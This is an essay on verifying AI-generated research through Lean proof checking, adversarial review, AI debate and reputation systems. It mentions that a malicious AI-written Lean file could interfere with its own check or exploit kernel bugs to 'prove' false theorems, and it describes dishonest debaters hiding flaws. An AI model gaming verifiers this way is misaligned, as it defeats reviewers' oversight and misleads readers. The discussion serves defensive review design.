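Formal proofs used to take too much work for routine use. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

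The kernel checks a proof without any information about who wrote it or how persuasive the accompanying paper is. The number of attempts doesn't matter either. If an agent writes 99 invalid proofs and then a valid one, the theorem is still true, so readers don't need a record of the failures, whereas one success reported from a hundred runs of a statistical test is almost worthless. Of all the checks a venue could use, formal proof checking comes closest to guaranteeing that the result would have been different if the claim were false.

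### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. He released it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong.

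Suppose one in 1,000 such claims is right. A favourable review with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a reader's confidence to 0.3%. To reach 99%, the reader would need a check with a ratio of about 99,000. Even if that check accepted every right proof, it could accept at most about one in 99,000 wrong ones.

Lean's users certified the proof the next day by working through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers.

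| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared its theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

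The first answer is strong because people wrote the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that work, and a journal accepted the paper 17 months before Alpöge's announcement. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could change the statement to suit the proof, much as an agent cannot change a plan it has deposited with an outsider.

Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a malicious file might interfere with the check. To guard against this, the checkers exported the proof as inert data and checked the exported version. Lean's manual recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

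In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports running separate checks on all 175,187 files and finding no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

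Using several kernels matters because a kernel can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. An agent could in theory exploit such a bug to "prove" something false, although Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. Checkers written by different people in different programming languages are unlikely to have the same bug, but they all use Lean's logic, so a flaw in that logic could make them all accept a false theorem. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

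These checks can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he could compile it, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A venue would do better to have its own machine than to borrow one.

### The classification of finite simple groups

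Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. More than 100 authors contributed to the human proof, which fills between 10,000 and 15,000 pages across hundreds of journal articles, according to Scientific American.

According to the Xena Project, by November 2026 the company Axiom Math had announced a formal proof that its own system had produced. One referee could hardly check a large set of articles together, but a proof program's kernel can check every step of a formal proof of any length.

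It is harder to establish whether the formal theorem is exactly the classification. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

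That evidence is better at ruling out some mistakes than others. If the library misdefined one sporadic group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. But if the library defined another entry so loosely that it covered groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

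### What the kernel does not check

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term *specification risk* for the danger that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

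This mistake is fairly safe, since nobody can prove the false version. Adding a condition that no numbers can meet would be more dangerous, because the theorem would then apply to no numbers and its proof would be trivial.

Authors can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If someone added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so an added axiom is easy to catch. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allows only the three standard axioms, and the proof by Alpöge and Claude uses just those.

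Lean code can also make a bad argument look rigorous. *The dissolution of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025) includes what it calls a formal Lean proof, but its argument depends on counting 1 as a prime number. Lean's kernel accepts unusual definitions and checks only what follows from them.

Mismatches between papers and their code are common enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. If a reader knows only that a paper in this collection has Lean code, the chance that the code covers its main theorem is about 87%, far below the reliability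 of the kernel.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a small website's report on its own pages, describes a similar problem. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

### The gap in the matrix multiplication preprint

OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication, released on November 24, 2026, has a subtler mismatch. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the method taught in school takes about *n*³ multiplications. Many researchers expected the *exponent*, the smallest power of *n* that any method can approach, to be 2, but the preprint puts it at exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large matrices would then multiply the work by at least about 4.8, compared with 4 if the exponent were 2.

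The Lean proof covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply. The theorem in the preprint also allows division, as Torres noted. The formal result alone doesn't rule out a faster method that uses division.

An older theorem appears to close this gap for the exponent. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions without changing the exponent, at least over infinite number systems such as the fractions. The preprint also covers finite number systems, but a general formula that works over one of those also works over a larger, infinite system containing it, so Strassen's result should be enough there too.

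Lean has not checked the preprint's bound for matrices of a particular size, which implies, for example, that multiplying two 256 × 256 matrices takes at least 131,072 multiplications or divisions. Anyone who needs that bound has to rely on the 111-page manuscript. Three of OpenAI's other manuscripts, none with Lean code, were withdrawn in October because of a sign error.

An outside group has since rebuilt the formal part. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two kernels accepted it. That makes an error in the formal proof less likely but doesn't extend the proof to division or to the bound for particular sizes.

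### Proofs that nobody understands

A proof can be correct even if no one can explain it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from three AI systems. The second draft has 265 pages and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

The GRH Polymath project is a larger attempt. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed it on Terence Tao's blog four days after Alpöge's announcement. Torres lists its goals as coordinating efforts to check and simplify the proof, producing a version that people can read, sorting out the related literature, and studying the new mathematics in the proof. If the project succeeds, readers will be no more certain that the hypothesis is true, but they may be able to use the proof's ideas on other problems.

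Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack understanding cannot even work out which answers they need. For example, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that one section of the matrix multiplication preprint implied a long-sought result about how large a circuit must be to test a list for repeated items. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI had spotted it.

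A venue that rewarded only valid proofs could make this problem worse. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for good explanations of why a result holds, since a new proof no longer shows that somebody understands the subject. Torres also describes a warning from the mathematician Eric Dolores-Cuenca about paper mills that use AI to solve important problems and sell the correct proofs to researchers to submit as their own. The kernel would accept these proofs because they are correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalization but fear that a badly run rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage.

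### A venue built on proof checking

In August 2026, Tao announced a registry of Lean-verified mathematics that is close to the kind of venue these checks make possible. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) describes three things that somebody has to establish about each result: that Lean accepts the proof, that the proof contains no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statement matches the description in words.

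Programs can do almost all of the first two jobs. The third takes judgement, but it is much less work than ordinary refereeing. A referee who compares a formal statement with a paper's main theorem can ignore the proof, even if it runs to 17 million lines. If Mathlib already has the field's definitions, the statement may be only a few lines long.

AI referees could help compare formal statements with the originals, and a venue could test them by planting altered statements, such as one with a missing case or an impossible condition. For now, people still have to make the comparison. Lean has checked the proofs in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, but the site warns that people must verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

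### What empirical research can borrow

A program can do the same kind of check on the parts of an empirical paper that follow from its assumptions by logic or calculation. These include the derivation of a statistical method, a claim that an algorithm always returns the right answer, and some claims about the best solution to a problem. In a simple case from Station, a program could confirm a circle packing without any information about how the agents had found it.

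Formal methods could also catch some errors in analysis code. Torres reports an example from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey, in which researchers specified a normal distribution with a variance of 2, but their software read the 2 as the standard deviation, which should have been about 1.4. A proof assistant could have rejected the code, but only if someone had written a correct formal specification that distinguished variance from standard deviation.

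Even for software, the proof often covers a simplified model. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to prove security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. According to Lean's website, the engineers then test the model against the production code. Those tests can reveal differences between the two but cannot rule them out for every possible input.

No proof can establish that data are genuine, that an instrument measured the right thing, or that a result will hold for other people or other models. A program can prove that no test question appears word for word in a model's training data, but deciding whether a paraphrase gave the answer away takes judgement. In Young's maze experiment, a formal proof could have shown that the statistics were correct, but Young had to put the maze on sand to discover that the rats were navigating by the sound of the floor.

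## Adversarial review: rewarding people and agents for finding errors

Finding a flaw like the noisy floor in Young's maze takes someone who suspects it and keeps looking. *Adversarial review* is meant to encourage this work by rewarding people or agents for showing that a claim is wrong.

### What the reward changes

An ordinary referee gains very little by finding a flaw. Any fee is the same for a thorough report as for a superficial one. Suppose another hour with the code has a 10% chance of turning up a serious error. A referee on a fixed fee has no financial reason to spend that hour. If finding a serious error earns $500, the hour is worth $50 on average, and a specialist has a reason to seek out the papers most likely to contain serious errors.

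Rewarding critics for finding errors also makes it more informative when they find none. Suppose that ordinary referees would expose 30% of false claims and well-paid critics 80%, and that both would wrongly discredit 5% of true ones. Surviving the referees then has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or about 1.4, and surviving the critics has one of 95/20, or about 4.8. A reader who initially gives a claim a 20% chance of being true should raise that to 25% if it survives the referees, or 54% if it survives the critics. An unclaimed reward is no evidence if nobody tried to win it, so a venue should publish how many critics looked at each paper and what they examined.

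The psychologist Ruben Arslan's experience is a small piece of evidence that inviting people to report errors isn't enough. He put up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his work. According to his *Bug Bounty Program*, it drew a single submission, which led to a published correction. He then began offering money.

### Error bounties

Arslan's idea came from software companies, which pay *bug bounties* to outsiders who report security flaws. He later joined a larger scheme called ERROR, based at the University of Bern. Malte Elson, a co-founder, warns that errors in published papers can lead a subfield into dead-end research questions, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. According to *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, the programme picks highly cited papers and pays an investigator to examine the text, materials, data and code, with higher payments for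 more serious errors. Authors who agree to the examination are also paid if their work proves reliable, which gives careful authors a reason to take part.

In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced that a review by Will Lowe had found a major error in a 2018 paper linking police use of lethal force to regional racial bias. The error affected a core conclusion, and the programme recommended that the authors seek a correction.

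Getting authors' permission has been harder than finding errors. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that, early on, authors had agreed for only 17 of 134 selected papers. Some data had disappeared, and some authors could not legally share theirs. Authors who expect their work to hold up are probably more willing to agree, so the error rate among the 17 may well be lower than among the 134. An AI-run venue can avoid this problem by requiring consent and complete files at submission.

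If an AI-run venue pays bounties for errors, an operator could submit a paper with a deliberate mistake and collect the bounty through a second agent. ERROR largely avoids this problem by choosing old, well-known papers. If the bounty comes out of a deposit that the author paid, the operator only collects their own money.

### Adversarial collaboration

When researchers disagree but critics can't point to a mistake, the two sides can set up an *adversarial collaboration*. They design a test together, usually with a neutral third person, agree beforehand which results would support each side, and publish jointly.

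Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of around $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth had found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the third party, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. Kahneman and Deaton's survey had measured degrees of unhappiness well but degrees of happiness badly.

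An ordinary referee on either side could have written a hostile report without changing anything. But the method is slow and needs two parties who care about the answer. Two agents running on the same model may not disagree about anything important, so an AI-run venue would have to assign them opposing positions, as in a debate.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents give opposing answers and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them was more truthful and useful. The judge can do this without understanding the whole subject, because each agent benefits from leading the argument to a point where the other is plainly wrong.

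Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises accuracy by five points. The critic replies that test questions leaked into the training data. The author denies it, and the critic names a test question and the line of the training file where it appears. The judge only has to compare the question with that line.

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had to identify each digit from only six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

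Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on more kinds of question. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge did not, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

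This pattern is encouraging for papers with code, because the debaters can open the files and the judge can check the few lines they quote. It is less encouraging for text-only review, where the debaters and the judge all have the same manuscript. Debate also has a weakness that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a flaw somewhere, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the step that fails. This could easily happen with long scientific arguments.

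The Alignment journal describes a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) to rebuild peer review along these lines. Author and reviewer would each try to persuade an AI arbitrator instead of each other. Allen-Zhu and Xu rank four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, auditing a review, and arbitrating once both sides have made their case. They argue that current models can already arbitrate reliably and are close to being able to audit reviews.

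Their experiments cover a single rejected ICLR paper, which is far too little to establish reliability. The ranking also assumes that both sides argue competently. If a reviewer misses the real flaw and raises a bad objection instead, the arbitrator may be right to side with the author even though the paper is unsound. So a venue still needs to know how many flaws its critics miss.

### Counting the errors that nobody found

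A venue can estimate this by planting errors. Suppose it puts 20 into a set of papers, and its referees find 14 of them along with 7 real errors. They found 70% of the planted errors. If they find real ones at the same rate, then

real errors present = 7 / 0.7 = 10

and 3 remain. With only 20 planted errors the detection rate is uncertain, and could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 88%, which puts the number of real errors between 8 and 15. Someone also has to confirm that the 7 are real. If 2 are false alarms, the estimate drops to about 7.

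Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Ecologists count fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the 10 are half of the total:

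total errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, so 4 remain.

This estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a paper has 20 errors that are easy to find and 20 that are hard. Each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 20 errors on average. About 14 will appear on both lists, mostly easy ones, and the formula gives a total of about 29 instead of 40. Errors that neither reviewer could find don't affect the estimate. The estimate can be too high if one reviewer checks the equations and the other the statistics, because their lists will then overlap very little. Both should therefore cover the whole paper.

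Different models share blind spots. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and ran one reviewing system on six different models. Individually, the models found between 33% and 72% of the errors. Together they found 83%, but they would have found over 99% if their misses had been independent. Some errors were presumably hard for every model, but a venue that assumed independence would still have greatly underestimated how many errors escape review.

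Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones, which inflates the detection rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to discard his first set of errors because the models found them too easily. He made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For instance, he removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Eleven systems together found 93 of the 100 errors in his final set, and the seven they missed were all deletions. The judges that Waks and Glocker tested also had trouble detecting missing items.

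*FLAWS* (2025) describes a way to plant errors that undermine a paper's main claims. A language model lists the claims, then alters the text so that one of them no longer holds. This avoids testing referees on trivial slips, but a central error isn't necessarily hard to find. If referees find real errors half as often as planted ones, the 7 real errors found in the earlier example imply a total of 20, with 13 still undiscovered instead of 3. It would be safer for a venue to publish totals estimated from planted errors as minimums.

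### How well AI finds real errors

AI models did poorly on an early test of finding real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so a person would have had to check about 16 reports for each match.

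By June 2026 the results were much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 errors in SPOT that involved equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

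The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% exaggerates the progress. The older figure covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% of errors when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more generous grader, and they don't report how many false errors their tool raised on these papers.

In their trials, researchers submitting to two computer science conferences could run the tool on their drafts. Of the 733 who answered a survey at ICML, 35% said it had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix, but only 65% thought its comments were mostly or entirely factual. At STOC, a theory conference, the figures were 12% and 56%. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer, but a third of ICML respondents reporting a serious gap is still a good result.

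Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both missed errors and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and also ran twelve reviewers on unaltered copies. Their own system, Skepthical, reads the cited papers, runs code to check numbers and uses algebra software to check equations. The table shows three of the stronger reviewers on the astrophysics papers.

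| Planted errors found | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Claude Code with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 27% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| General | 82% | 73% | 56% |
| All | 71% | 61% | 61% |

An average detection rate can be badly misleading when the rates for different types of error vary this much. If GPT-5.5 found seven numerical errors, the estimated total would be about 9, but if it found seven citation errors, the estimated total would be 38. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, whereas Skepthical had to download them. Skepthical lost its advantage on machine-learning papers, which the models seemed to know better.

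On unaltered papers, judges rejected under 10% of most systems' definite objections as clearly false. For mathematical objections, the rate was higher, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own module checked the mathematical objections, so that check isn't an independent test of Skepthical.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides the data to try the planted-error method on published work. A checker based on GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 machine-learning papers. People examined 316 of these reports and confirmed 83%. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors. This suggests about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6). Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, such as a wrong symbol.

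Because small mistakes are so common, asking whether a paper contains an error is nearly useless. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given, and one did so for almost every article. A bounty should therefore depend on how much an error undermines the paper's conclusion.

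### When objections cost almost nothing

GPT-5.5 found Litvak's planted errors for about four cents each, but it made about seven comments for every planted error it caught, and somebody would have to check them all. Paying reviewers to find errors can add to that work.

The software project curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed security flaws. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) reports that the share of valid submissions was once over 15% but was under 5% from 2025 onward. These figures cover all submissions, not only those made with AI, though the project's founder partly blamed poor AI-generated reports.

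True objections can be a burden too. For over fifty years, the computer scientist Donald Knuth gave a credit of $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books. He stopped looking at new reports after November 25 because readers with language models were sending them faster than he could read them (Knuth 2026, *Moratorium*). Most of the recent reports were duplicates. A public, searchable list of known errors would prevent much of this duplication, and Knuth plans to accept reports for each book again once he has updated its list.

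Research papers are open to a worse version of this problem. Maier (2026), in *Letter Mills*, describes a hypothetical doctoral student who receives a polite email alleging a fundamental flaw in the student's new paper. The critic has filled in a detail the paper omits with an assumption and had AI work out the consequences. Another objection relies on an old version of the code. The mathematics can be correct but irrelevant to what the student did.

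The critic wants to publish a comment in a famous journal because it looks like a research paper on a CV. *Nature* requires critics to contact the original authors before submitting a comment, so the student has to start checking the objection before any editor has decided whether it deserves an answer. Maier calls an operation that produces such comments at scale a *letter mill*. A venue could reduce the harm by screening objections before they reach the author and by not counting a comment as a paper.

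A venue could also require objections to run as code. A critic who says that test data leaked would submit a script that finds the leaked items, much as the guest editor in the agent society turned referees' criticisms into scripts. The script should run on the exact files behind the published result, which a venue with good provenance records already has. That would settle the objection based on old code in minutes. An assumption about how the data arose is harder to check this way, since a script can contain the same wrong assumption. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a milder rule. Its form for reporting security flaws asks for supporting evidence and an explanation of the impact.

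For objections that need human judgement, the venue can ask for a deposit. Write *B* for the bounty, *D* for a deposit that the critic loses if the objection fails, and *c* for the cost of producing the objection. Objecting is profitable on average when the chance of success is above

(*D* + *c*) / (*B* + *D*)

With a bounty of $100 and a cost of 10 cents, the deposit makes a large difference.

| Deposit | Lowest chance of success at which objecting pays |
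|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| $25 | 20% |
| $100 | 50% |

Suppose an operator sends 1,000 objections, of which ten succeed. Without a deposit, the operator spends $100 and collects $1,000. If each objection takes $20 of somebody's time to check, the venue spends $20,000. With a $25 deposit, the operator forfeits $24,750 on the 990 that fail, which pays for the checking.

Large deposits also drive away honest critics, because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects a fifth of valid objections and never upholds an invalid one, a critic who is 60% sure of an objection has a 48% chance of winning. For a $100 reward, that critic gains $35 on average with a $25 deposit, but loses $4 with a $100 deposit. A venue could return the deposit when an objection was reasonable but wrong, and keep it only when the critic had not checked something obvious. Critics who can't afford the deposit may need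 a waiver, which the venue would have to limit. GitHub restricts how many reports newcomers can submit until they have shown that their reports are good.

### After an objection succeeds

ERROR can recommend a correction, but the journal decides. Paying people to find errors achieves very little if the venue then leaves the paper uncorrected, so the venue needs fixed steps for handling the errors they report. The author should get the objection and a deadline for answering it. If the dispute will take a while, the venue can post a notice of concern on the paper. If the error is real but the conclusion still holds, the paper needs a correction. If the conclusion no longer has support, the venue should retract the paper. Maier describes a similar range of measures at *Nature*'s publisher, which reserves retraction for work whose integrity is substantially undermined or that breached research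 ethics.

The notice also has to specify what was wrong and where. Zong and Zhang would attach every check to a particular claim in a particular version of a paper, and link it to later revisions, corrections and retractions. An agent that looks up the claim would then also find the objection, and could tell whether a new version had fixed the error or only reworded the sentence.

Later papers may rely on a claim that proves wrong, and journals handle this badly. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only about 5% mentioned the retraction. An AI-run venue could automatically notify everyone whose paper cites a retracted one, but if every such paper carried a warning, the warnings would soon be meaningless. If 1% of papers are retracted and each paper cites 30 others,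 about 26% of papers will cite at least one retracted paper. If the warning then spreads to papers that cite those, nearly every paper will carry one.

Most citations give background that a paper's conclusion doesn't depend on. If a typical conclusion rests on two earlier claims, warnings limited to those would reach about 2% of papers directly. The venue needs to know which claims these are, and Ma's proposed graphs of claims and evidence would record them, provided someone checks the links. The later paper's authors could then rerun their analysis without the withdrawn result. If their conclusion holds, the venue removes the warning. Otherwise, their paper needs a correction too.

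## Reputation: what a track record is worth

A venue can correct or retract a paper only after somebody has checked it. If a venue audits a tenth of its papers, readers of the rest can still look at how the same author's earlier papers fared when audited. A *reputation* lets a reader rely on those past checks when nobody has checked the present claim.

Suppose that 20% of a venue's papers are sound. A simple way to estimate the chance that an author's next paper is sound is to pretend that the author began with five audited papers, one of them sound, and then add the real audits:

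estimate = (1 + papers found sound) / (5 + papers audited)

| Real audits | Found sound | Estimate for the next paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 43% |
| 10 | 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 18 | 76% |
| 20 | 20 | 84% |

The figure of five rests on a guess about how much authors differ. If they hardly differed, a good run would mostly be luck, and the imaginary record would have to be much longer.

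The estimate makes sense only if the same author wrote the next paper and the audited ones, and if someone else verified the outcomes. Reputation can also deter bad work, but only if the author has something to lose. All three conditions are harder to meet when the author is an AI agent.

### Whose record it is

An operator can replace the model behind an agent's name overnight. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) suggest giving each research agent a tracking identifier, much like a serial number on a microscope. Somebody would then have to decide when an updated agent is still the same agent, a question they raise but leave open. A venue could settle it crudely by giving less weight to audits from before the change. At half weight, 20 clean audits would count as 10, and the estimate would fall from 84% to 73%.

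Copies are awkward in a different way. If a hundred agents run the same model with the same prompts and tools, an audit of one is evidence about all of them, which is more than anyone can say for the members of a human laboratory. But an operator can also keep the lucky copies and retire the rest. Suppose that each of the hundred produces sound papers a fifth of the time, and that the venue accurately audits three papers by each. The chance that at least one agent passes all three audits is

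1 − (1 − 0.2³)¹⁰⁰ = 55%

Readers who see only that agent would estimate a 50% chance that its next paper is sound, when the true chance is 20%. This is the same problem as unreported failed experiments, except that the unreported failures are whole agents.

A venue therefore needs two records. The record of competence should follow the exact combination of model, prompts and tools, which a hash can identify. The record of conduct should follow the operator across every agent they have run. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing work has not fully solved how to link a user, a piece of code and responsibility for it in a way others can verify.

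A single score would also hide which subjects an agent has worked on. Twenty sound papers on image classification are little evidence that an agent can do good research in economics. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research network that represents trust mainly through audit and credit records for each task, so a reader can look up the relevant ones.

### Cheap names and suspicion of newcomers

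A bad record does no harm to someone who can drop it by changing names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a woman who told false stories of illness in an online support group and joined another whenever a group expelled her. They used game theory to work out how much easy name changes harm everyone else.

In their model, people meet in random pairs each round. Two people who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history. If names are permanent, people can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so cooperating earns more points in the long run. If people can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer and avoid the punishment.

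A community can deter cheating by letting established members sometimes take advantage of newcomers at first, which makes a new name worth less than an old one with a good history. This is more robust than having everyone agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheats. That agreement also deters cheating in theory, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole community.

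Honest newcomers pay these dues too. When a share α of the players leaves each round and new ones take their place, the average payoff per round is about

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under permanent names. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round, and 14% if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Some suspicion of newcomers is simply the price of free names.

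An AI-run venue can at least make the burden on newcomers useful. It could audit the first five papers from every new operator, at the operator's expense, and label the papers unproven until the audits are finished. A cheat who returned under a new name would pay for the audits again, and readers would learn whether the papers were sound.

A plain entry fee is simpler, but Friedman and Resnick show that it works badly when some people are much richer than others, because a fee high enough to stop a wealthy cheat may also keep out honest people with little money. They prefer a certificate that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who the person is, then signs a pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The pseudonym doesn't reveal the person's identity, but anyone the community expels cannot get a second one.

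### One operator, many identities

An attacker can also create many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities, for instance by posing as all three favourable referees for their own paper. This is called a *Sybil attack*, and Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* that a network with no central authority can't realistically prevent it.

The most natural defence against fake identities is to require each identity to do work that one participant could do only once, such as solving a hard computational puzzle in a limited time. But an operator with a thousand times the computing power of the participant with the least can pass as a thousand participants. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the operator can also solve puzzles one after another and create as many identities as it likes.

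Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, ten dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. Even a single operator with modest resources can create many identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. In a network with 1,000 honest members, the operator can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

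Only an authority that gives each person one identity can rule out Sybil attacks completely. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this usually takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive at scale, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. It is easier for a venue to certify operators, let each of them run as many agents as they like, and count all of an operator's agents as one participant.

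### EigenTrust and a ring that praises itself

Many online networks have no such authority and calculate reputations from members' ratings of each other. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) presents the best-known method for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off harmful files as genuine ones.

EigenTrust starts with each agent's own experience. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the number of good dealings that agent *i* has had with agent *j* minus the number of bad ones, or zero if the bad ones outnumber the good. Dividing by the agent's total gives the share of its trust that goes to *j*:

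*c*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ

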